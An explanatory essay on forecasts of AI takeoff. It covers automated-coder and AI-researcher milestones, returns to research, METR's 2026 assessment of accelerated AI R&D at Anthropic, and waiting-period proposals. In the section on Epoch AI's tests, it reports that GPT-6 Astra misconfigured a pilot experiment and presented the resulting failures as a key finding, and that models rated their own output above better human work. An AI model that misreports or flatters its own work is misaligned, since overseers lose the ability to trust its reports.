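An SC has to do all of a company's coding and be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff. A company could therefore stop needing human coders well before it had an SC. The Automated Coder (AC) marks that earlier point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

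The simulation uses a hypothetical test that it can calculate. A leading company of today loses all its human coders and gets the AI instead, which can use 5 percent of the company's computing power. The AI is an AC if the company's work then goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The test uses a company of today because a later one with far more chips could pass by running more copies of a weaker AI.

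| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace all of a company's coders, using 5 percent of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Qualify as an AC, and use 1 percent of computing power to match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Do the same on the same budgets, but with taste that exceeds the best researcher's by twice the gap between the best and the median |
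| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Automate those jobs at a level that exceeds the best human's by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

The new SAR only has to match the best researchers, whereas AI 2027 also required it to be faster and more numerous. The SAR's budget for research taste is smaller than its budget for coding because companies now put more labour into writing code than into choosing experiments.

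The test for TED-AI and ASI assumes the AI has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI doesn't have to do all the jobs at once, but half of the US's AI computing power must be enough for it to do any tenth of them. This requirement falls between Davidson's AGI, which needs only enough computing power for one copy, and his 100 percent mark, which needs enough to replace everyone.

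Comparing AI with the best human requires a scale that extends beyond the best existing human. AI Futures Project imagines drawing endlessly many researchers from the process that produced a company's staff, as if from parallel Earths. It finds the AI's percentile among them and converts this into standard deviations above the median. If a company's best researcher is one in a thousand, that researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. An SIAR must be another 6.2 standard deviations higher, a level that only about one in 10^20 of the imagined researchers would reach.

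The median professional in the ASI test is also hypothetical. It is the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who has taken the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. This definition keeps the bar from depending on how many people are in a profession and how able they are.

In AI 2027, both milestones between SC and ASI concerned AI research, so the forecast gave no date at which AI would match human experts at work in general. The TED-AI milestone adds one, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues now use it when they plot their AGI forecasts. Its date is less reliable than those for AC and SAR because the model simulates AI research and then converts research ability into general ability, a step that AI Futures Project calls very rough.

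### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

AI 2027 used one method to forecast when SC would arrive and another to forecast what would follow. The AI Futures Model uses the same equations throughout, but its simulation has three stages because the main limit on progress changes when AI reaches AC and again when it reaches SAR.

The forecast for the period before AC depends on AI's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured by how long a person would need, that AI can complete with a given reliability. A forecaster guesses what time horizon an AC must have and extrapolates from existing AI to find how much effective compute that would take. The simulation then calculates when a company will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research along the way.

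Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. They reason that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, but it doesn't determine how sharply the curve bends. With plain exponential growth, Kokotajlo's date for AC moves five years later, to 2034. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, points out that changing how sharply the curve bends could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

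When AI first does all the coding, people still choose the experiments. The time from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves. In December, Lifland estimated that an experiment chosen by a company's best researcher is worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. To become an SAR, an AI that begins with median taste must therefore learn to choose experiments that are 3.7 times as valuable.

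After SAR, AI research no longer needs people. Better taste leads to better AI, which in turn has better taste. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company lacks the chips to run all the experiments its AI could program. In some runs, AI goes from SAR to ASI within months. In others, progress stops accelerating, and AI reaches ASI only after the company has obtained much more computing power.

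### The ratio between successive doublings

Whether the acceleration continues depends on two opposing effects. AI gets better at choosing experiments, but useful ideas also get harder to find. AI Futures Project combines them in a ratio called b:

b = time for one doubling of the AI R&D speed-up / time for the doubling before it

If b is below 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. If it is above 1, each takes longer. Small differences in b add up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

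| b | Months for 5 doublings | Months for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 22 | 78 |

The ratio follows from r, the measure of returns to research effort. For the speed-up to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but AI does the work twice as fast:

b = 2^(1/r) / 2

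When r is 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel out, and b is also 1. AI Futures Project found that the AI 2027 simulation had used an r of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which puts b between 0.64 and 0.78. It summarises this as about 0.7. (The r of about 4 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess of five human-only years would give 0.59, so their published reasoning was more aggressive still.)

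In the new model's median case, b is about 1.2, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last if better research taste is the only driver of progress. The inputs are very uncertain, though, and b is below 1 in 38 percent of the simulations. In 17 percent it is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

Three estimates determine b: how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much software improves for a given amount of research. AI 2027 had already estimated the gap between researchers, and the new estimate of how research improves software is fairly optimistic, so AI Futures Project attributes most of the slowdown to the estimate of how quickly taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland had in effect guessed this rate in April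 2025. For the new model, the forecasters looked at how long AI has taken to pass through the human range on various other measures. This gives the estimate some basis in data, but research taste may not improve at the same speed as the skills in those measures.

A median b above 1 doesn't mean that takeoff usually stalls, because the calculation of b leaves out the company's growing supply of chips and any further gains from automated coding. The simulation includes both. AI 2027 assumed no growth in training compute, so the new model gives a faster takeoff than AI 2027 would for the same b. It gives a 38 percent chance (the same figure by coincidence) that AI goes from SC to ASI as fast as in AI 2027's median case, although b is that low in only 17 percent of runs. The extra chips also shorten some of the runs that would otherwise have taken decades. As a result, the new forecast gives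 less weight than AI 2027 to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

### The December 2025 forecasts

Lifland published the model's results with his own inputs, and then an adjusted forecast that allows for factors missing from the model:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustment hardly changes the chance of a takeoff in under a year. It mostly moves probability from takeoffs longer than three years to takeoffs of one to three years, whose share rises from 17 to 30 percent. As a result, most takeoffs last less than three years, whereas most last longer in the model's own results.

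Lifland's main reason for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts is that it leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. This automation would matter most in the runs where better research taste isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, because new chips could still lead to ASI within three years. He also expects companies with a vast supply of AI labour to move into kinds of research that need fewer experiments, which the model doesn't allow for. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model probably make its takeoff too fast, but he gives them less weight than the reasons to expect a faster takeoff.

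Kokotajlo also moves some probability from the slow end to the fast end, for much the same reasons. He trusts the model less about takeoff than about when AC will arrive, and writes that disputes over how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about any one input.

The two forecasters are less sure how the length of takeoff relates to its date. In the model, takeoffs that start earlier tend to be faster. Among runs that reach SC in 2027, 35 percent have a b below AI 2027's median value, about twice the share in all runs. This is partly because the forecasters specified that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. But Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast. By then companies would have accumulated a huge stock of chips, and the first methods to cross the threshold would probably use them inefficiently, leaving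 a lot of room for quick improvement.

The new model also predicts a later start to takeoff. With central inputs, SC arrives in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the version of the earlier model that also assumed faster-than-exponential growth. About two of those five years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before SC. Slower growth in chips and staff, limited computing power for experiments, and revised inputs each add roughly a year.

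By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had reversed some of this delay. They moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings AC forward by about half a year. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the interval between AC and TED-AI stayed about the same length.

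### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

It is hard to forecast when AC will arrive by extrapolating time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon AC requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August, call this a huge weakness and doubt whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. They keep this method but add two others, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

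Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

time to AC = doubling time × log2[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. If the uplift in August 2026 were only 1.2, AC would arrive about a year later.

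An AC by itself only matches the human coders, but it can make them 20 times as productive. This is because AI can do most coding tasks long before it can do the hardest ones, and people can spend all their time on those. By Davidson's 1/(1 − x) rule, an uplift of 20 requires AI to do 95 percent of the work. The full model gives a median uplift of 32 at AC, which corresponds to about 97 percent.

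This is also the method's weak point. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post objected that a large uplift for human coders doesn't show that AI can do the work without them. If AI can't do some essential task, the work stops when the people are removed, however fast they were with AI's help. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable sign of how close it is to doing all of it. The commenter later allowed that the error could go either way. The best coders might pass an uplift of 32 well before a manager could do without them, or managers might start giving work directly to AI long before coders reach that uplift.

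The third method extrapolates the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for AI ability. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches AC, then find the corresponding score. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. Another commenter noted that competition could hold revenue down while AI kept improving.

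All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the inputs were measured, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs before seeing the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift calculation when he chose his inputs for it.

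Each forecaster combined the methods, with the most weight on uplift, and then made personal adjustments. Their forecasts for AC still differ widely:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

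Kokotajlo's median is earlier than the simple calculation suggests because, in the full model, uplift grows faster as AC approaches. All of these dates soon changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

The method used to place AC also affects the length of the interval. If the method places AC at a higher level of capability, AI has less left to improve before TED-AI, so takeoff from AC is shorter even though the later stages are unchanged.

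Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's August median for TED-AI was November 2028, a month before his median for SAR. The formal tests allow this order, even though a TED-AI is supposed to match top experts at everything, including AI research. A TED-AI can fail at 5 percent of remote jobs and still qualify, while an SAR has to work within a small share of one company's computing power. Separate adjustments to the two forecasts could also have reversed the order.

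### Training runs, caps and floors

The August revision also lengthened the simulated takeoff. In the December version, a better algorithm improved a company's AI as soon as someone discovered it. In practice, the company must first train a new model with the algorithm, and the revised simulation includes the time this takes.

The delay matters most in the fastest takeoffs. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes three months, the tenth takes less than four days. A company that needs weeks to train a model can't put improvements to use at that pace. Including the training run therefore makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's other changes make them more likely. After seeing early results from a test of AI's research taste, he estimated that taste improves about a tenth faster than he had previously assumed, and he raised his estimate of the gap between the best and median researchers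 from 3.7 to 4.

Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecasts for the first time in this update, adjusted both ends of his range for the time from AC to TED-AI. He expects automated chip research and production to make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he caps each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. A simulated takeoff of 12 years is therefore equally likely to become 2, 5 or 10 years or to stay at 12. Half of the takeoffs that were longer than five years remain so, which is a larger share than his expectation would suggest.

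For the fastest takeoffs, Halstead worries that the model has overlooked research steps that must happen one after another, as it had previously overlooked training runs. He gives each simulated takeoff shorter than six months a 25 percent chance of being lengthened to six months.

AI Futures Project's earlier documents had implied that its forecast dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be no such slowdown. From August on, every forecast is conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. An 18-month interval therefore means that AI could get from AC to TED-AI in that time if nobody slowed it down, and the actual interval could be much longer.

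### Using the interval to study slowdowns

Researchers can use such a forecast as a baseline for measuring the effect of a slowdown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that the full-speed interval from AC to TED-AI is 1.5 years, citing AI Futures Project. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, the time a rival country would need to catch up.

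The two promises together allow 18 + 12 = 30 months to reach TED-AI. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to make the final AI 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. At its estimated productivity, this research would take about 17.2 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as estimated.

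This threshold depends on the length of the interval. With the rest of the scenario unchanged, a one-year takeoff would leave 24 months and raise the threshold to 72 percent, while a three-year takeoff would lower it to 36 percent. Gan uses a single length, although Lifland's adjusted forecast in December 2025 gave a 30 percent chance that AI would get from AC to ASI in under a year and a 40 percent chance that it would take more than three.

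Gan's equations also show that progress could be uneven over the 18 months. AI research at TED-AI is ten times as fast as at AC with the same computing power, and computing power doubles every six months. If quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's example, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from AC to TED-AI. A regulator who waited until then would have only about three months left.

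Other researchers have used the AI Futures Model to test a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He suggested in November 2026 that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, would delay ASI by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

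*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which AI Futures Project had published a day earlier, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by about 2 months and TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, and he considers these assumptions generous. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days, or about four months, falls within his range for TED-AI, although they measure the delay to ASI. Both calculations use the same model, so their agreement is a check on the arithmetic but not on the model's assumptions.

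By Lifland's figures, the waiting period would also lengthen the time from SAR to TED-AI by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. Having to use a 60-day-old model is a greater handicap late in takeoff, because AI then improves much more in 60 days than it did at the start.

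## Has the interval begun? Evidence from 2026

Most forecasters start the interval either when AI can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks or when it reaches Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human coders than stop using AI to code. By December 2026 AI had probably not reached AC or the stricter superhuman coder milestone in AI 2027. It is harder to tell whether AI had passed the 20 percent mark, because nobody measures that share.

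### The 20 percent mark

No government tracks Davidson's measure, which depends on what firms could profitably do within a year if they tried. Statistical offices record what people and firms have done, such as hours worked and wages paid. To track the measure, they would need a vast survey of tasks and wages, and would have to repeat their tests of AI models every few months as better ones came out.

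People who build tests for AI have little reason to measure it against all paid work either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they expect the best models to matter most in a few fields and think tasks shouldn't be chosen by their share of the economy. That makes sense for comparing the best models, but nobody can convert a score on such a test into a share of all paid work.

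Epoch AI tested AI more directly by giving it the regular work of Epoch's staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria by which Epoch AI would judge an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

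Davidson counts the smallest pieces of a job, while Epoch AI grades whole assignments, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI can do 82 percent of this work, or none of it. If a report takes 20 small tasks and AI does only 16 of them well, the report fails, but by Davidson's count AI can perform 80 percent of the tasks, provided that a firm could profitably divide the work that way. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them makes the share that AI can do look smaller than it is.

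The Remote Labor Index, an older test of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, comes closer to measuring a share of paid work. A reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues notes that the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but that figure dates from the time of GPT-5, and much better models have since replaced those agents. Together, these results make it unlikely that AI is close to 100 percent, but they can't distinguish 10 percent from 30.

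Revenue understates the true share because competition from free models keeps prices below what the work is worth. If a firm pays $20 for AI to do what used to cost it $1,000 in wages, only the $20 counts as revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

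Actual use also lags behind what AI can do. When AI's work on an assignment meets only 65 percent of the criteria, someone has to check and repair it, so a firm may keep giving the assignment to an employee until AI can do all of it. Many firms haven't begun the changes that using AI would require. AI companies also keep some of their strongest models for themselves, so outside customers can't yet buy access to everything AI can do.

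### How close AI is to AC

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the code the company added in September. This does not establish that Anthropic had reached AC, which depends on how the company would fare without its engineers. They still decided what to build, directed the work and reviewed it.

AI's share of the code can also rise without AI taking over any of the engineers' existing work. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90 percent of the code. Even if AI did take over 90 percent of the existing work, the 1/(1 − x) rule would give an uplift of 10, below the 20 to 32 that AI Futures Project estimates for AC.

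More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the gain in research was much smaller, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In the discussion of his argument, one participant says they can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

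Anthropic's estimate of who leads the work is more relevant. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which is a reason to be careful with them, because Epoch AI found in its November test that models preferred their own output to better human work.

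Scores rose less sharply on another internal test, which measures how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, an unreleased model 62.8 percent, and Mythos 5 50.3 percent.

Estimates of uplift range from almost no gain to twelvefold. In an experiment METR published in February 2026, AI made software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR believed this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues compare this with an April survey of Anthropic staff, in which the average estimate was 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. They also cite Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all labour in AI research, of which coding is only a part.

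By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of 12. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, explains that they did so by adding emoji reactions to informal polls in the company's chat system. He doubts such figures, partly because people may give a higher answer when asked for a multiple than when asked for a percentage. An uplift of 12 means being 1,100 percent more productive, which few people would claim. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are poorly calibrated when answering such surveys.

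OpenAI asked its researchers something closer to the AC test. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep using the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3. His numbers fit a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers:

1 / √(1 − 0.40) ≈ 1.3

By the same rule, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast would rather lose 98 percent of them than give up the AI, and he suspects that few people at Anthropic would make that choice. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.2's own contribution, so the full uplift at OpenAI must be higher than 1.3. Still, 40 percent of the staff is far short of all the coders, which AC requires.

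The choice among these estimates changes the projected date of AC by years. The table applies AI Futures Project's August formula to each estimate, assuming that uplift is 20 at AC and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. It counts months from each measurement.

| Evidence | Uplift | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment | 1.04 to 1.2 | 44 to 33 |
| OpenAI staff survey | 1.3 | 30 |
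| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 13 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 4 |

Even the highest estimate falls short of 20. If it is right, however, AC could arrive in early 2027.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, whereas surveys measure how much faster people feel they have become. It published the result on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

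Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to information. METR's list of what it received, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes data on each stage of training, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

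METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

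Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make its recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Epoch AI's November test gives some support to the second explanation, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index but differ by 17 points on real work.

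Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That argument is hard to defend when the internal models are included.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026, but called this figure substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

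Outsiders can't check that share. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. It also acknowledged that much of this material was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence may therefore be stronger than the public evidence without being conclusive.

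Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. Its public risk report in August described the boost that AI gave its research as large but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

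Doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates the required speed-up in three steps. The first step divides AI progress into better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software must supply all of the extra progress. If software normally accounts for half of total progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the total, and if it accounts for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

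Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour grows, labour has to grow by the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, a company that has been moving faster for several months has already found the easier ideas, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate is an uplift of about 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This is close to the 12 that staff reported in October, but both figures are imprecise enough that the match could be a coincidence.

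### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which is 80 percent of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8). AI Futures Project had expected much less. Its model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup at least that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, which were the most aggressive of the three forecasters'.

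In August, the same group had judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At 80 percent, the 16 months since publication would have covered about 13 months of the scenario. By November, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These results are compatible because the August grade covers the scenario's predictions in general, while the November comparison covers only the speed-up, which matters most for takeoff.

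A speed-up of 1.7 is still far from the 5 that AI 2027 assigned to a superhuman coder, the milestone that starts its interval. The AI 2027 figure covers only software, while the 1.7 covers all progress. By the reasoning in Cotra's first step, 1.7 for all progress means 2.1 to 2.4 for software alone, which is less than half of the AI 2027 figure.

To turn the new estimate into dates, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher:

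| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

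The full model gives the earliest date for two reasons. It allows further automation to speed up progress, whereas the first three methods assume it won't. Also, in most of the runs that match METR's estimate, AI already has high research taste, which in the median case equalled a median researcher's by September 2026. When the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates move later, because AI's contribution then grew more slowly than in most of the matching runs.

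Filtering a model's runs in this way is risky when the model assigned the observed result such a low probability, because the few runs that remain may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions. The methods also share much of their evidence, since METR's estimate, the staff surveys and the automation figures all come from inside one company.

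All the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts imply a short interval. If a forecaster gives SAR a 70 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50 percent chance, and TED-AI can't come first, then TED-AI also arrives by the end of that year in five out of seven cases where SAR does. In those cases, if SAR arrived in July, TED-AI would follow within six months.

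The interval from AC is short too. If AI had not reached AC when the forecast appeared on 10 November, reaching TED-AI before 2028 would make the whole interval shorter than 14 months. Kokotajlo's August medians for AC and TED-AI were already 12 months apart, so the November forecast changed the dates far more than the interval.

### Reasons to expect a longer interval

METR measured progress in a field where AI companies have plenty of data and can test their results quickly. Tadepalli points out that the findings are evidence about when AI will automate AI research, but not about how long the step from SAR to TED-AI will take. People who expect a long takeoff often think the need to gather data in other fields will slow that step, and METR's findings shouldn't change their minds about that.

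He also thinks Anthropic's researchers had more compute for experiments than the usual trend would have given them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 of the 1.9 to explain. The extra compute is likely, because a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive, but the amount is unknown.

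Tadepalli sees another reason for doubt in Google's progress. Google's new Gemini models have caught up on public tests, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If help from internal AI determined which company led, Google should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli admits that Google may still lag in unreleased models.

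In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Better AI has supplied much more research labour than he expected. This labour has also sped up research without more compute growth, which he takes as evidence against economists who argue that a shortage of compute would cancel the gain. But the shortage could still have that effect later, and some new algorithms may only work at larger scales of training.

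If Davidson is right, the interval could start much earlier without becoming much shorter. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't accelerate further. That is well below the 25-fold speed-up that AI 2027 used at the start of the step after SAR.

Some who take METR's result seriously also give later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little under 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Erdil, who started the GATE project, gave a much later median of 2040 for full automation in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If AI could already readily automate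 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2026, Erdil's median would make Davidson's interval about 14 years long, nearly five times what Davidson forecast in 2023.

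## How the choice of milestones changes the answer

Published forecasts of takeoff length range from under a year to more than four years, and much of the difference comes from which milestones forecasters choose as the start and end. The table gives lengths in years.

| Start and end | What counts as reaching them | Length | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks in the general economy | AI could profitably replace everyone doing the tasks, after at most a year of adjustment | 2.9 | Davidson, June 2023 |
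| 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks in AI software and chip research | The same test, for research tasks only | 4.3 | Davidson, June 2023 |
| AGI to superintelligence | AI does about all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, then far better | Under 1 | Davidson, June 2023 |
| SC to ASI | AI codes as well as a company's best coder, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as there are researchers, then far surpasses the best professional at everything | About 1 | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 |
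| AC to ASI | AI can replace a company's coders, then far surpasses the best human in 95 percent of remote jobs | Over 3 in the model, 1 to 3 in Lifland's own view | AI Futures Project, December 2025 |
| AC to TED-AI | AI can replace a company's coders, then do 95 percent of remote jobs | 1, between Kokotajlo's median dates | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 |
| SAR to TED-AI | AI can replace a company's researchers, then do all white-collar work | No median, but both may arrive in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |

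The two 20-to-100 rows are the only pair that differs in just one respect, the choice of tasks. Davidson took both from the same simulations and applied the same test, so the extra 1.4 years comes from that choice.

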